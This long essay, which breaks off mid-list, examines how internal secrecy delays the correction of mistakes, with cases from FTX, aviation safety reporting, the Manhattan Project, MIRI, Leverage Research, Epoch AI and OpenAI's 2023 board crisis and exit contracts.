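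Anyone at FTX who noticed a problem had hardly anyone to report it to. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* quotes John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, as saying he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls". Ray also told the court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, and that Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted his messages and encouraged employees to use them too. The news came from outside the company when a journalist published details of Alameda's balance sheet in early November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX failed within days.

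The fraud was secret, which delayed its discovery, but several influential people had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's character. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, people began telling leaders of effective altruism in 2018 that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent in running Alameda. Those who heard included the philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run a large grant-making organization. TIME's sources said that the leaders played down the warnings and took his money anyway. In less than nine months of 2022, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, which Beckstead led, gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes, including over $33 million to organizations connected with MacAskill.

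MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, and Karnofsky did not respond to them. When the scandal broke, MacAskill wrote that he had put his trust in Bankman-Fried and that "if he lied and misused customer funds he betrayed me". Effective Ventures, the parent body of several of the movement's organizations, commissioned a law firm to investigate and later reported that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. It did not publish the full findings, so outsiders could not see what the firm had learned about the earlier warnings.

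In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee defended the people who had left, pointing out that they quit before FTX began and so could not have known first-hand about the improper relationship between the two companies. This is right as far as the fraud goes. It is also fairly common for people to complain that a former colleague is a dishonest manager, and very few such managers turn out to have stolen billions of dollars.

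But the leaders did not need to predict a fraud to act. Even if the complaints were only half true, they were a good reason to ask whether FTX had a working board and an independent check on its dealings with Alameda before tying the movement's finances and reputation to the company. Secrecy doesn't explain why leaders who had heard the complaints failed to insist on these safeguards. Trust in a fellow believer and the size of the donations seem better explanations, though it is hard to measure how much either mattered.

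Secrecy probably did more harm to people further from the leadership. Hundreds of people accepted grants from Bankman-Fried's fund or planned their careers around it, and few of them can have known what the leaders had heard in private. Someone deciding whether to leave a job for a two-year grant would have wanted to know. The leaders had real reasons to be discreet, since the accusations were unproven and repeating them widely could have been unfair. But they could still have looked into the complaints and told prospective grantees that there was a dispute about how he ran his business.

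### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation shows that keeping one thing secret can help people learn about another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

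The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. But the FAA can also take away a pilot's licence, so people were reluctant to confess to it. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong, with a name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and can phone the person with questions. They then return the part of the form with the name on it and keep no copy. The analysts send urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can act, and NASA publishes many of the reports, without names, in a database anyone can search.

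Unlike readers of an anonymous leak, the analysts know who the reporter is for as long as they need to, and after that nobody knows.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still put it on the pilot's record. But it will not fine or suspend the pilot if the violation was unintentional, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their mistakes.

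The system has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. This is good evidence that many people will admit mistakes if it is safe to do so, but much weaker evidence of how common any mistake is, because people choose what to report and NASA does not check most of what they say. As with Edmondson's hospital units, a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, crew training and many other things also changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

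Collecting warnings also does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Pilots had used NASA's reporting system to report close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport in the years before January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided there, killing 67 people. Nobody had hidden those reports, but NASA, which can pass on warnings, cannot make the FAA move a helicopter route.

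An AI company that copied the system would have trouble keeping reporters anonymous because of the company's size. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. If only six people work on a project, their manager can probably guess who wrote a report about it. A scheme covering several companies would protect reporters better, provided an outside body with no power over their careers ran it.

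### Cases that come to light

These cases are a poor guide to how often secrecy does harm, because they include only secrets that came out. Oak Ridge, for example, is famous because Feynman told the story well.

The Manhattan Project as a whole is the obvious counterexample. It formally began in August 1942 and produced two kinds of atomic bomb in three years, under very strict secrecy. It also corrected at least one major mistake. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that in April 1944 Segrè's group reported that plutonium made in reactors contained a large proportion of an unwanted isotope. This isotope splits spontaneously and would have set off the planned plutonium bomb too early. Segrè's evidence was at first only a few counts on a detector. By that summer Los Alamos had dropped the design, despite having put a great deal of work into it, and reorganized around a different and much harder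 one.

Kantrowitz would attribute this to scientists who had only just arrived from open research. The contrast with Oak Ridge suggests another explanation. Los Alamos was secret to the world but fairly open inside, so Segrè could take his result straight to people who understood it and had the authority to change the plan. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory full of leading physicists differs from a factory in many ways besides its secrecy rules. But both sites belonged to the same project at the same time, and Segrè found the problem at both, so the comparison is better evidence than either story alone.

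Openness inside the laboratory carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union and drove secrets to Santa Fe. Tighter compartmentalization might have limited what he could steal. The secrecy rules at Oak Ridge did not stop him, but they kept the plant's engineers from learning things that he was able to pass to the Soviets.

Hindsight can also distort the evidence within a single case. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, but the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan thinks this was because the investigators were looking for people who could explain a bad decision. The commission also examined risk charts only for the boosters. Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on them and accused NASA of playing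 Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other parts of the shuttle, including parts that had never caused a disaster.

Investigators of an AI company could easily make the same mistake. After an accident, they might find a message in which an engineer warned of exactly what went wrong, and conclude that her managers had buried it. To judge whether the managers should have recognized its importance, the investigators would also need to read the other warnings the managers received that month, including those about problems that never occurred.

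## Accounts from inside AI safety nonprofits

Most of what outsiders know about secrecy inside AI safety nonprofits comes from written accounts by former staff and the replies of their former colleagues. No commission has examined the files of one of these organizations, as one examined NASA's after *Challenger*. The record is fullest for MIRI. Its leaders published their reasons for secrecy, former researchers described working under it, and the leaders later reported how the secret research had gone.

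### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research based on ideas from its executive director, Nate Soares, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, a method that gradually adjusts the numbers in a network to improve its answers. MIRI thought the resulting systems would be too opaque to make safe, and hoped to find a different basis for AI that people could understand from the start.

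Soares (2018) called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can think about it clearly using concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why he could not tell in advance which insights were safe to publish. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's results were like this, the organization should spread them widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's results were like that, publishing them might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Soares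 thought it could take five or ten years to find out which kind of insight MIRI had.

His other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He compared its work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations. He also thought researchers worked better when they weren't imagining how their ideas would look to others.

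Soares claimed that secrecy had helped MIRI's researchers think. He said that many of them, himself included, had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet worked through. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. Bernstein's factory experiment makes this plausible, but Bernstein could measure output by counting phones, while Soares had only the researchers' impressions. Having fewer interruptions on a retreat could also explain the effect.

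The post lists five costs of the policy:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from its insights as they came.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping research private would bring social costs and extra administration.

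None of these is about whether MIRI's own staff could challenge its strategy. The loss of outside feedback comes closest, and Soares expected MIRI to bear that loss more or less in full. He may have assumed that internal debate would be unaffected or even improve, since the policy as he described it limited only what MIRI shared with outsiders. Axios called the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet", but it was judging MIRI's secrecy toward the public.

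### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she writes that MIRI became very secretive early in 2017, when its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner than they had before. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she says she learned almost nothing about them.

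By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. This made the executive responsible for connecting what different researchers knew, and an executive who liked an idea might not look very hard for evidence against it.

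This is nearly the opposite of what Soares promised in 2018, when he argued that keeping research secret from outsiders would let researchers share ideas with each other earlier. Both descriptions could be accurate, since they concern different years. Taylor also recalls complaining about the rule and thinks MIRI may have changed it.

Taylor also found it hard to question one of the beliefs behind the strategy. She doubted that human-level AI was coming soon, and wanted to write a blog post estimating when it would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that a serious public conversation about it would make AI come sooner. AI has since advanced fast enough that the leaders' view looks considerably better than hers. But MIRI was secretive partly because its leaders expected AI soon, so if they had been wrong, the staff would have needed some way to tell them.

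Her follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), argues more generally that MIRI asked employees and donors to accept its secrecy because the information was dangerous. They could not check how dangerous it was, she writes, because "the information necessary to evaluate the justification for that suppression was itself suppressed."

Any organization that keeps secrets from its own staff faces this difficulty. It is less serious if staff can see the rules and the reasoning behind them, as at Conjecture, or if someone they trust has seen the secrets and can vouch for the decision. Without such a safeguard, a researcher who doubts the secrecy can only trust the leaders or leave.

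Taylor did not think her time at MIRI was wasted. She enjoyed much of the research, believed the job had been good for her career, and doubted that Google or a university would have been better for her.

### What others remembered

Soares replied to Taylor that he remembered the rule's history differently. As he recalled, several researchers wanted to do closed research and then argued at length about what should be private. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but were less sure about the list of people working on it. He remembered trying to get everyone back to their research by saying something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing leadership announce the policy at a meeting, but acknowledged that not everyone remembered this.

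In both versions, MIRI considered keeping even the membership of projects private, and Soares served as a go-between. They differ on whether this was an order or an offer of help. The difference matters when judging Soares's intentions, but a junior researcher who takes her director's suggestion as an order will stop asking questions even if he meant it as help.

Several readers defended such rules. One pointed out that people who do classified work for the American government routinely cannot discuss a project with colleagues in the same small group, and sometimes cannot admit that it exists. Another argued that an organization should adopt secrecy rules early, because by the time it discovers something dangerous it may be too late to start. A third had the impression that many MIRI researchers preferred to say little because this was easier than tracking exactly what they could say. Taylor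 replied that the rule she described had been compulsory.

She also had a good answer to the comparison with classified work. The rule against asking hid only who was on a secret project, and a rival would learn almost nothing from that about how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say "I'm on a secret project" and stop there, as Conjecture's policy later did. Researchers could then have talked freely about everything else.

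Classified work is also an awkward model for an organization that wants its staff to report problems. One reader who had done such work at an American company believed he might lose his clearance if he told the security office about money troubles or poor mental health. This gave employees a reason to hide such problems until they became serious.

Other parts of Taylor's account held up less well. She had written that Soares was unhappy about a particular critic of MIRI talking to "his" employees. Soares remembered a different visitor, and said he had only asked a researcher whether he wanted to be having those long conversations, then left them alone when the researcher said yes. Taylor said she had heard the story second-hand, and added a correction. She also corrected a passage that implied Soares had claimed to know how to build human-level AI. One reader listed many places in the second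 essay where, in his view, she had presented inferences about people's motives as events.

The angriest dispute was about Taylor's health. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017, four months after leaving MIRI, and she counts the secrecy among its causes. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, put much more blame on the influence of a circle of MIRI critics she belonged to. Taylor disputed this at length. Essays and comments can't establish what caused the episode, and the cause has little bearing on whether MIRI told researchers not to ask about each other's work. On that point her account is fairly credible, because Soares's recollection supports part of it, but her reports of what other people meant are much less reliable.

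### The failure of the secret research

In a December update, MIRI (2020) reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares said neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to new experiments. By early 2024, MIRI had put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research.

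The dates fit the view that MIRI noticed and admitted its own mistake better than the view that secrecy had protected the mistake for almost four years. In December 2019, MIRI said it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results, and it gave up a year later. Four years is not long for speculative research, since many doctoral students take longer to finish a thesis.

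The leaders also had reasons to carry on, since the ideas were largely their own and donors had given MIRI more than $6 million that year. Kantrowitz would have predicted that a secret project built on its directors' favourite idea would be very hard to stop. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped it themselves, and MIRI told its donors that it would not hold its usual winter fundraiser while its plans were unsettled. This counts in favour of small organizations whose leaders care more about the goal than about being right.

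Still, the leaders might have stopped sooner if more people, such as outside experts, had seen the work. Soares had expected to lose those experts' feedback, but it is doubtful that he would have listened to it, even if they had correctly told him in 2018 that the approach wouldn't work. That year he guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical interest in the new research, and he had often found that readers of MIRI's published papers misunderstood its aims.

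MIRI's explanation of how it changed its mind is better evidence for a delay. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside. MIRI reported that living and working together had shortened their feedback cycles and led them to change direction more often, and that the biggest change was abandoning the 2017 research. If closer contact helped them see the problem in 2020, closer contact in 2018 might have helped them see it earlier. However, MIRI credited the quiet surroundings and the company of other researchers, and did not suggest that its secrecy rules had kept people apart in Berkeley. By 2020 the researchers also had three years of thin results, which may have contributed to the decision.

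Nobody has published an example of the rules keeping a researcher's criticism from people who would have understood it, such as a 2018 message explaining why the approach was failing. Taylor can't provide one because she left a few months after the research began.

The harm from secrecy was clearer after the research failed. MIRI described the abandoned approach in little more than a sentence, as an attempt to find foundations for safe AI that did not rely on gradient descent, so researchers elsewhere could not judge which of Soares's three explanations was right. Someone with a similar idea might spend years repeating the work, or drop a good idea because MIRI's version failed for some accidental reason.

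Soares also did not include secrecy among his three explanations. Most of MIRI's other research remained undisclosed by default, and the update did not discuss whether this policy had sped up the work, as he had predicted in 2018 that it would. There is no public sign that MIRI's leaders reconsidered the policy when they reconsidered their research.

### Thomas Kwa's project

Less than two years later, a small team started another project at MIRI under similar restrictions. Thomas Kwa worked on it from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time until March and quarter-time after that. He and several teammates discussed it in a conversation titled *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023).

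The team set out to study the "sharp left turn", MIRI's name for a situation in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new problems but its good behaviour does not. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. He didn't tell them most of his detailed ideas about how intelligence works, because he thought the ideas were close to insights that could help someone build more powerful AI. The team had to work out much of this without him. Kwa thought the project would probably have gone better if Soares had told them everything.

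The team also shared little with outsiders. According to Kwa, they feared that if they talked to other alignment researchers, Soares's way of thinking might spread through the field, reach OpenAI and speed up its work. The project's purpose was to absorb this way of thinking, so almost any idea the team had might contain some of it. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each insight had come from, and this discouraged them from sharing at all.

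Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI. He pointed out many problems with the research and with the team's idea of how it would do any good. Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had heard these criticisms sooner. In particular, Shlegeris doubted that the team's ideas were different enough from those of other computer scientists to lead to easy discoveries the others had missed.

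This is the best evidence from MIRI that secrecy delayed a correction. The criticism was available, one conversation was enough to convey it, and a member of the team says it would have changed what he did. The delay was probably only months, because the project lasted a year and Kwa had already cut his hours in March after noticing that it lacked concrete problems to work on.

Kwa later made a rough estimate of the danger, giving a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for building more powerful AI. If it was useful, he thought the chance of its spreading was about 15% if the team was careful and 50% if they talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 2% with care and 7.5% with wide discussion, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Earlier in the project, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which raises the difference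 to about 16 points. He warned that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters.

The calculation compares being careful with talking to lots of people, but the team could also have talked to just one person. Shlegeris was a very good choice of critic, and talking to him in the autumn of 2022 would have added only a small part of those 5 points. Even someone who shared Soares's fears could have favoured that conversation.

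Soares's account is quite different. In a comment added to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he recalled that Vivek Hebbar, another member of the team, had asked him to be a mentor. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his time, and the six-week schedule was a compromise that neither of them liked much. He said elsewhere that his privacy agreement was with Hebbar, and that the team's obligations were to Hebbar's own judgement rather than to him. He said he had tried to tell the whole team this but may not have succeeded. He claimed only that some of his ideas might be dangerous, and he observed that most ideas don't work.

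Kwa then amended his account to say that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. The team may therefore have spent a year following a stricter rule than anyone intended. Taylor and Soares's disagreement over the rule against asking may have started in a similar way. When leaders say that some information could endanger the world, a conscientious employee who is unsure what the rules allow will be much more cautious than they require.

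Kwa's teammates judged the restrictions less harshly. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found them basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of the alignment problem. Peter Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

Both of them, like Kwa, also blamed poor communication with Soares. Gillen guessed that it had slowed the project by a factor of two. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood him, and that this taught the team to voice less disagreement. Kwa had many objections he was afraid to raise. A team like this could have struggled to correct its mistakes even without secrecy rules. MIRI later planned to warn new staff about Soares's style before they worked with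 him, show them accounts from people who had, and let them start with a trial period. This correction relied on people being willing to describe their experience openly.

Kwa had also heard from former MIRI employees about a more familiar kind of compartmentalization. His interviewer described people being asked to build one part of something without knowing its purpose, which made it hard to choose how to build it. Feynman's soldiers at Los Alamos were in the same position until he told them what their numbers meant. But the MIRI account is second-hand, and Kwa's own team had the opposite problem, since nobody had given them a definite part to build.

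### Leverage Research and Epoch AI

Leverage Research was a nonprofit that studied psychology rather than AI, but it recruited from the same circles as MIRI and also had a plan to save the world. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of it in October 2021. According to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, which quotes Curzi at length, a supervisor told her that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, might be the best philosopher who had ever lived.

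Members of Leverage "debugged" each other in long sessions about their beliefs and emotions. Curzi wrote that senior people debugged their juniors, never the reverse. Some of those leading the sessions also lived with the person they were questioning, or made decisions about her funding. Leaders could therefore learn about everyone's private doubts, while staff learned little about the leaders' doubts. A junior member who wanted to discuss whether Anders was wrong might instead find herself discussing why she felt that he was.

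The original group broke up in 2019. Curzi said that people signed an unofficial non-disclosure agreement as they left, agreeing not to speak badly of the organization. She said she also stayed silent for two years because she feared the response and because it took her years to trust her own judgement again. The agreement may not have been the main thing that kept her quiet, since self-doubt alone can stop someone from speaking.

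Anders responded with a public letter expressing sympathy and encouraging others to describe their experiences. One former member credited him with ending the group when he realized he was in over his head. So at Leverage, as at MIRI, the person in charge stopped the project before public criticism from former staff forced him to. The silence afterwards mostly affected outsiders, including people in similar groups who might have recognized what was happening to them. Taylor, for example, wrote about MIRI only after reading Curzi's account.

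The evidence about Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, is better because it includes dated public documents. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it had paid mathematicians to write for testing AI systems. It did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Its contract prevented it from revealing the partnership until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, on 20 December. That day OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath, and Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

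In January 2025 people noticed the acknowledgement and complained. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their problems, and a few said they might have refused to contribute. Within days Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He promised more openness and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch explained publicly who owned the problems and prepared a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

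In this case, secrecy clearly delayed a correction. Epoch's leaders knew about the funding all along, and Epoch admitted the mistake within days once the people most likely to object found out. The funding was secret because a developer wanted confidentiality and a small nonprofit that needed the money agreed to it, not because the information was dangerous. Recognizing this mistake was easy, unlike judging whether MIRI's research would work, so the mathematicians could be useful critics as soon as they had the facts.

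### Who writes, and who can't

Most people who have worked at these organizations have not written about it. Those who do are more likely to have had an unusually bad experience or to have left over a disagreement. Some people with milder experiences also wrote about them, including Gillen and a researcher with MIRI funding who said the disclosure policy had no direct effect on them because they published most of their work anyway. But they wrote mainly in reply to critics, and would otherwise have had little reason to describe rules they found tolerable.

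The accounts are also less independent of each other than they look. Taylor's first essay compares her experience with Curzi's point by point, and she said that Curzi's account had helped prompt her memory. Some of the parallels between MIRI and Leverage may exist because she looked for them. She also wrote four years after the events. Kwa's conversation is stronger evidence in this respect, since it took place the month his project ended and several teammates could add to it or disagree.

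Readers' reactions can discourage the next person from writing. Taylor's first essay had a score of more than 200 on the forum LessWrong before Alexander commented on it. By the time she wrote the second essay, the first had fallen to 61 and his comment had reached 382. A former employee with a similar story would have seen a psychiatrist discuss Taylor's mental health in public and hundreds of people approve, though the scores may have changed because readers learned something that made her account less convincing.

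Secrecy also hides some of the evidence about its own effects. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa left out some details of his research methods because he was unsure what Soares would want him to share. His interviewer had talked to other people about working with Soares, but said that a "confidentiality-cloud" hung over all those conversations, so he could not tell which changes would help. People who did secret research at MIRI between 2017 and 2020 know whether anyone inside saw the failure coming. If they still feel bound not to describe the research, they can't explain what the warning signs were, even if they would gladly say that there were some.

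## Board information and exit contracts at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023–2024

A lawsuit has produced some of the evidence about OpenAI that is missing for MIRI. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman for abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers questioned former directors and executives under oath. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not settle whether Altman had been honest with his board, because Musk did not sue over that.

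Many of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman. Their testimony is still better evidence than anonymous quotations in the press, because OpenAI's lawyers could question them and some admitted things that weakened their own accounts.

### What the directors did not hear

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors. On 17 November the outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with the board.

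Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, in The Verge). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board had complained about it. Zilis is close to Musk, whose lawyers represented her at the trial, but she and Toner agree on this point.

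Altman's side can reasonably argue that failing to mention ChatGPT to the board may have been an ordinary misjudgement. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model much like ones customers could already use, and hardly anyone at the company foresaw how popular it would be.

In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety committee of the two companies had approved it. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test during the meeting. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India release among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman.

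The board's main job was to make sure that OpenAI kept to its mission, but it learned of a skipped safety review by luck, much as Los Alamos learned of the danger at Oak Ridge. This does not prove that Altman deliberately hid the test.

Relations got worse in October 2023, when Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. McCauley testified, according to the same article, that Altman then lied to another director by telling him that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If so, Altman was misleading the directors about each other as well as about the company. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra.

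Altman rejected this picture of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, Global News reported.

### Sutskever's memo

Toner said the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. According to Fortune (2026), she said the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause" for the decision. Each incident might have looked minor to a director who heard about it in isolation, but the executives who worked with Altman every day were much better placed to see a pattern.

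The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who later gave similar testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

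Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He had not proposed it earlier because he thought most of the board was too friendly with Altman, so he waited until enough directors had left. At the trial, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters. The independent directors went without that evidence for a year if he began collecting it in late 2022, but he had less to give them if he was only considering the removal during that time.

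In either version, internal secrecy does not explain Sutskever's silence very well. He was a director, and no rule stopped him from talking to the others. He kept quiet because he expected the board not to act, which is also one of the most common reasons ordinary employees give for staying silent. Secrecy better explains why the independent directors took so long to worry, since Altman controlled most of what they heard.

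The board also kept its inquiry secret. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He withheld it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

As a result, hardly anyone checked the memo. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, the company's lawyer, thought the new GPT-4 Turbo model needed safety committee review. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. He also repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, without contacting the colleague who had reportedly told her. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him.

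At the time of the deposition, Sutskever still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. This does not show that the memo was wrong, and Murati had witnessed much of what it described. But the directors dismissed Altman on evidence that a few confidential interviews could have greatly strengthened or weakened.

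### Four days without an explanation

The directors told the staff little more than they had told the public. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The executives warned the board in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and said this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right in principle, since the nonprofit did not exist to preserve a business, but she was asking people to accept the loss of their company without telling them why.

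Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to give examples because so many had come from Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive. This was a decent reason for discretion, but discretion left others free to supply the explanation. McCauley testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

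The letter is poor evidence of what employees thought of Altman's honesty. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have cost them a lot of money.

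The staff might not have supported the directors even if they had seen the evidence. Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone and still wanted Altman back, because she thought the company was about to fall apart. But she also objected to the secrecy, and testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

People still disagree about whether dismissing Altman corrected a mistake or was itself a mistake. Even if the directors were right about him, their silence lost them support that they needed to make the decision last. Their secrecy had also kept them away from people who could have told them if they were wrong.

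### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It found that the board had not dismissed him because it thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or that the company was developing them too fast. Nor had the board acted over the company's finances or over what it had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but hurriedly and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, the new chair, said on a call with reporters that it was "simply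 a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman".

The summary does not say whether Altman had misled the directors. It says they lost trust in him, which is true whether he had lied to them repeatedly or they had misunderstood him. It also says their public statement accurately gave their reasons, but this means only that they sincerely thought he had not been candid. The summary lists groups to whom the company had supposedly made no worrying statements, but it leaves out the board, the one group that said Altman had deceived it.

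Zilis testified that this bothered her most about the affair because, in her view, the public never learned what had happened. WilmerHale had good reason to protect the people it interviewed, but without naming any of them, OpenAI could have published a yes-or-no finding on whether Altman had given the board false information.

The summary's statement that safety was not the reason for the dismissal also counts against the simplest version of the critics' account, in which the directors acted because they had discovered a danger that Altman had hidden. Toner's and McCauley's testimony mostly fits the summary. They said they could not rely on what Altman told them, which would make it harder for them to oversee safety even if nothing dangerous had happened yet.

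Within four months of the dismissal, OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created new board committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The directors had known for a year that they were not being kept properly informed, so the public crisis seems to have prompted changes that their private complaints had not. It is less clear that these changes fixed the original problem. A hotline helps junior employees report misconduct, but the old board had lacked information that the chief executive himself should have volunteered.

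### How OpenAI's exit contracts worked

During the review, OpenAI was still giving departing employees contracts that many of their colleagues had never heard of. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the contracts in May 2024.

The way OpenAI pays people helps explain why the contracts were so effective. Much of an employee's pay comes as equity, a claim on part of the company's value. It vests in stages, and people in Silicon Valley regard vested equity as money already earned. Because OpenAI is a private company, holders can usually sell only when it arranges a sale, called a tender offer.

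Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents that show how the process worked:

1. A letter told the departing employee that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested equity.
2. The papers she had to sign barred her from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of her life. They also barred her from telling anyone that the agreement existed.
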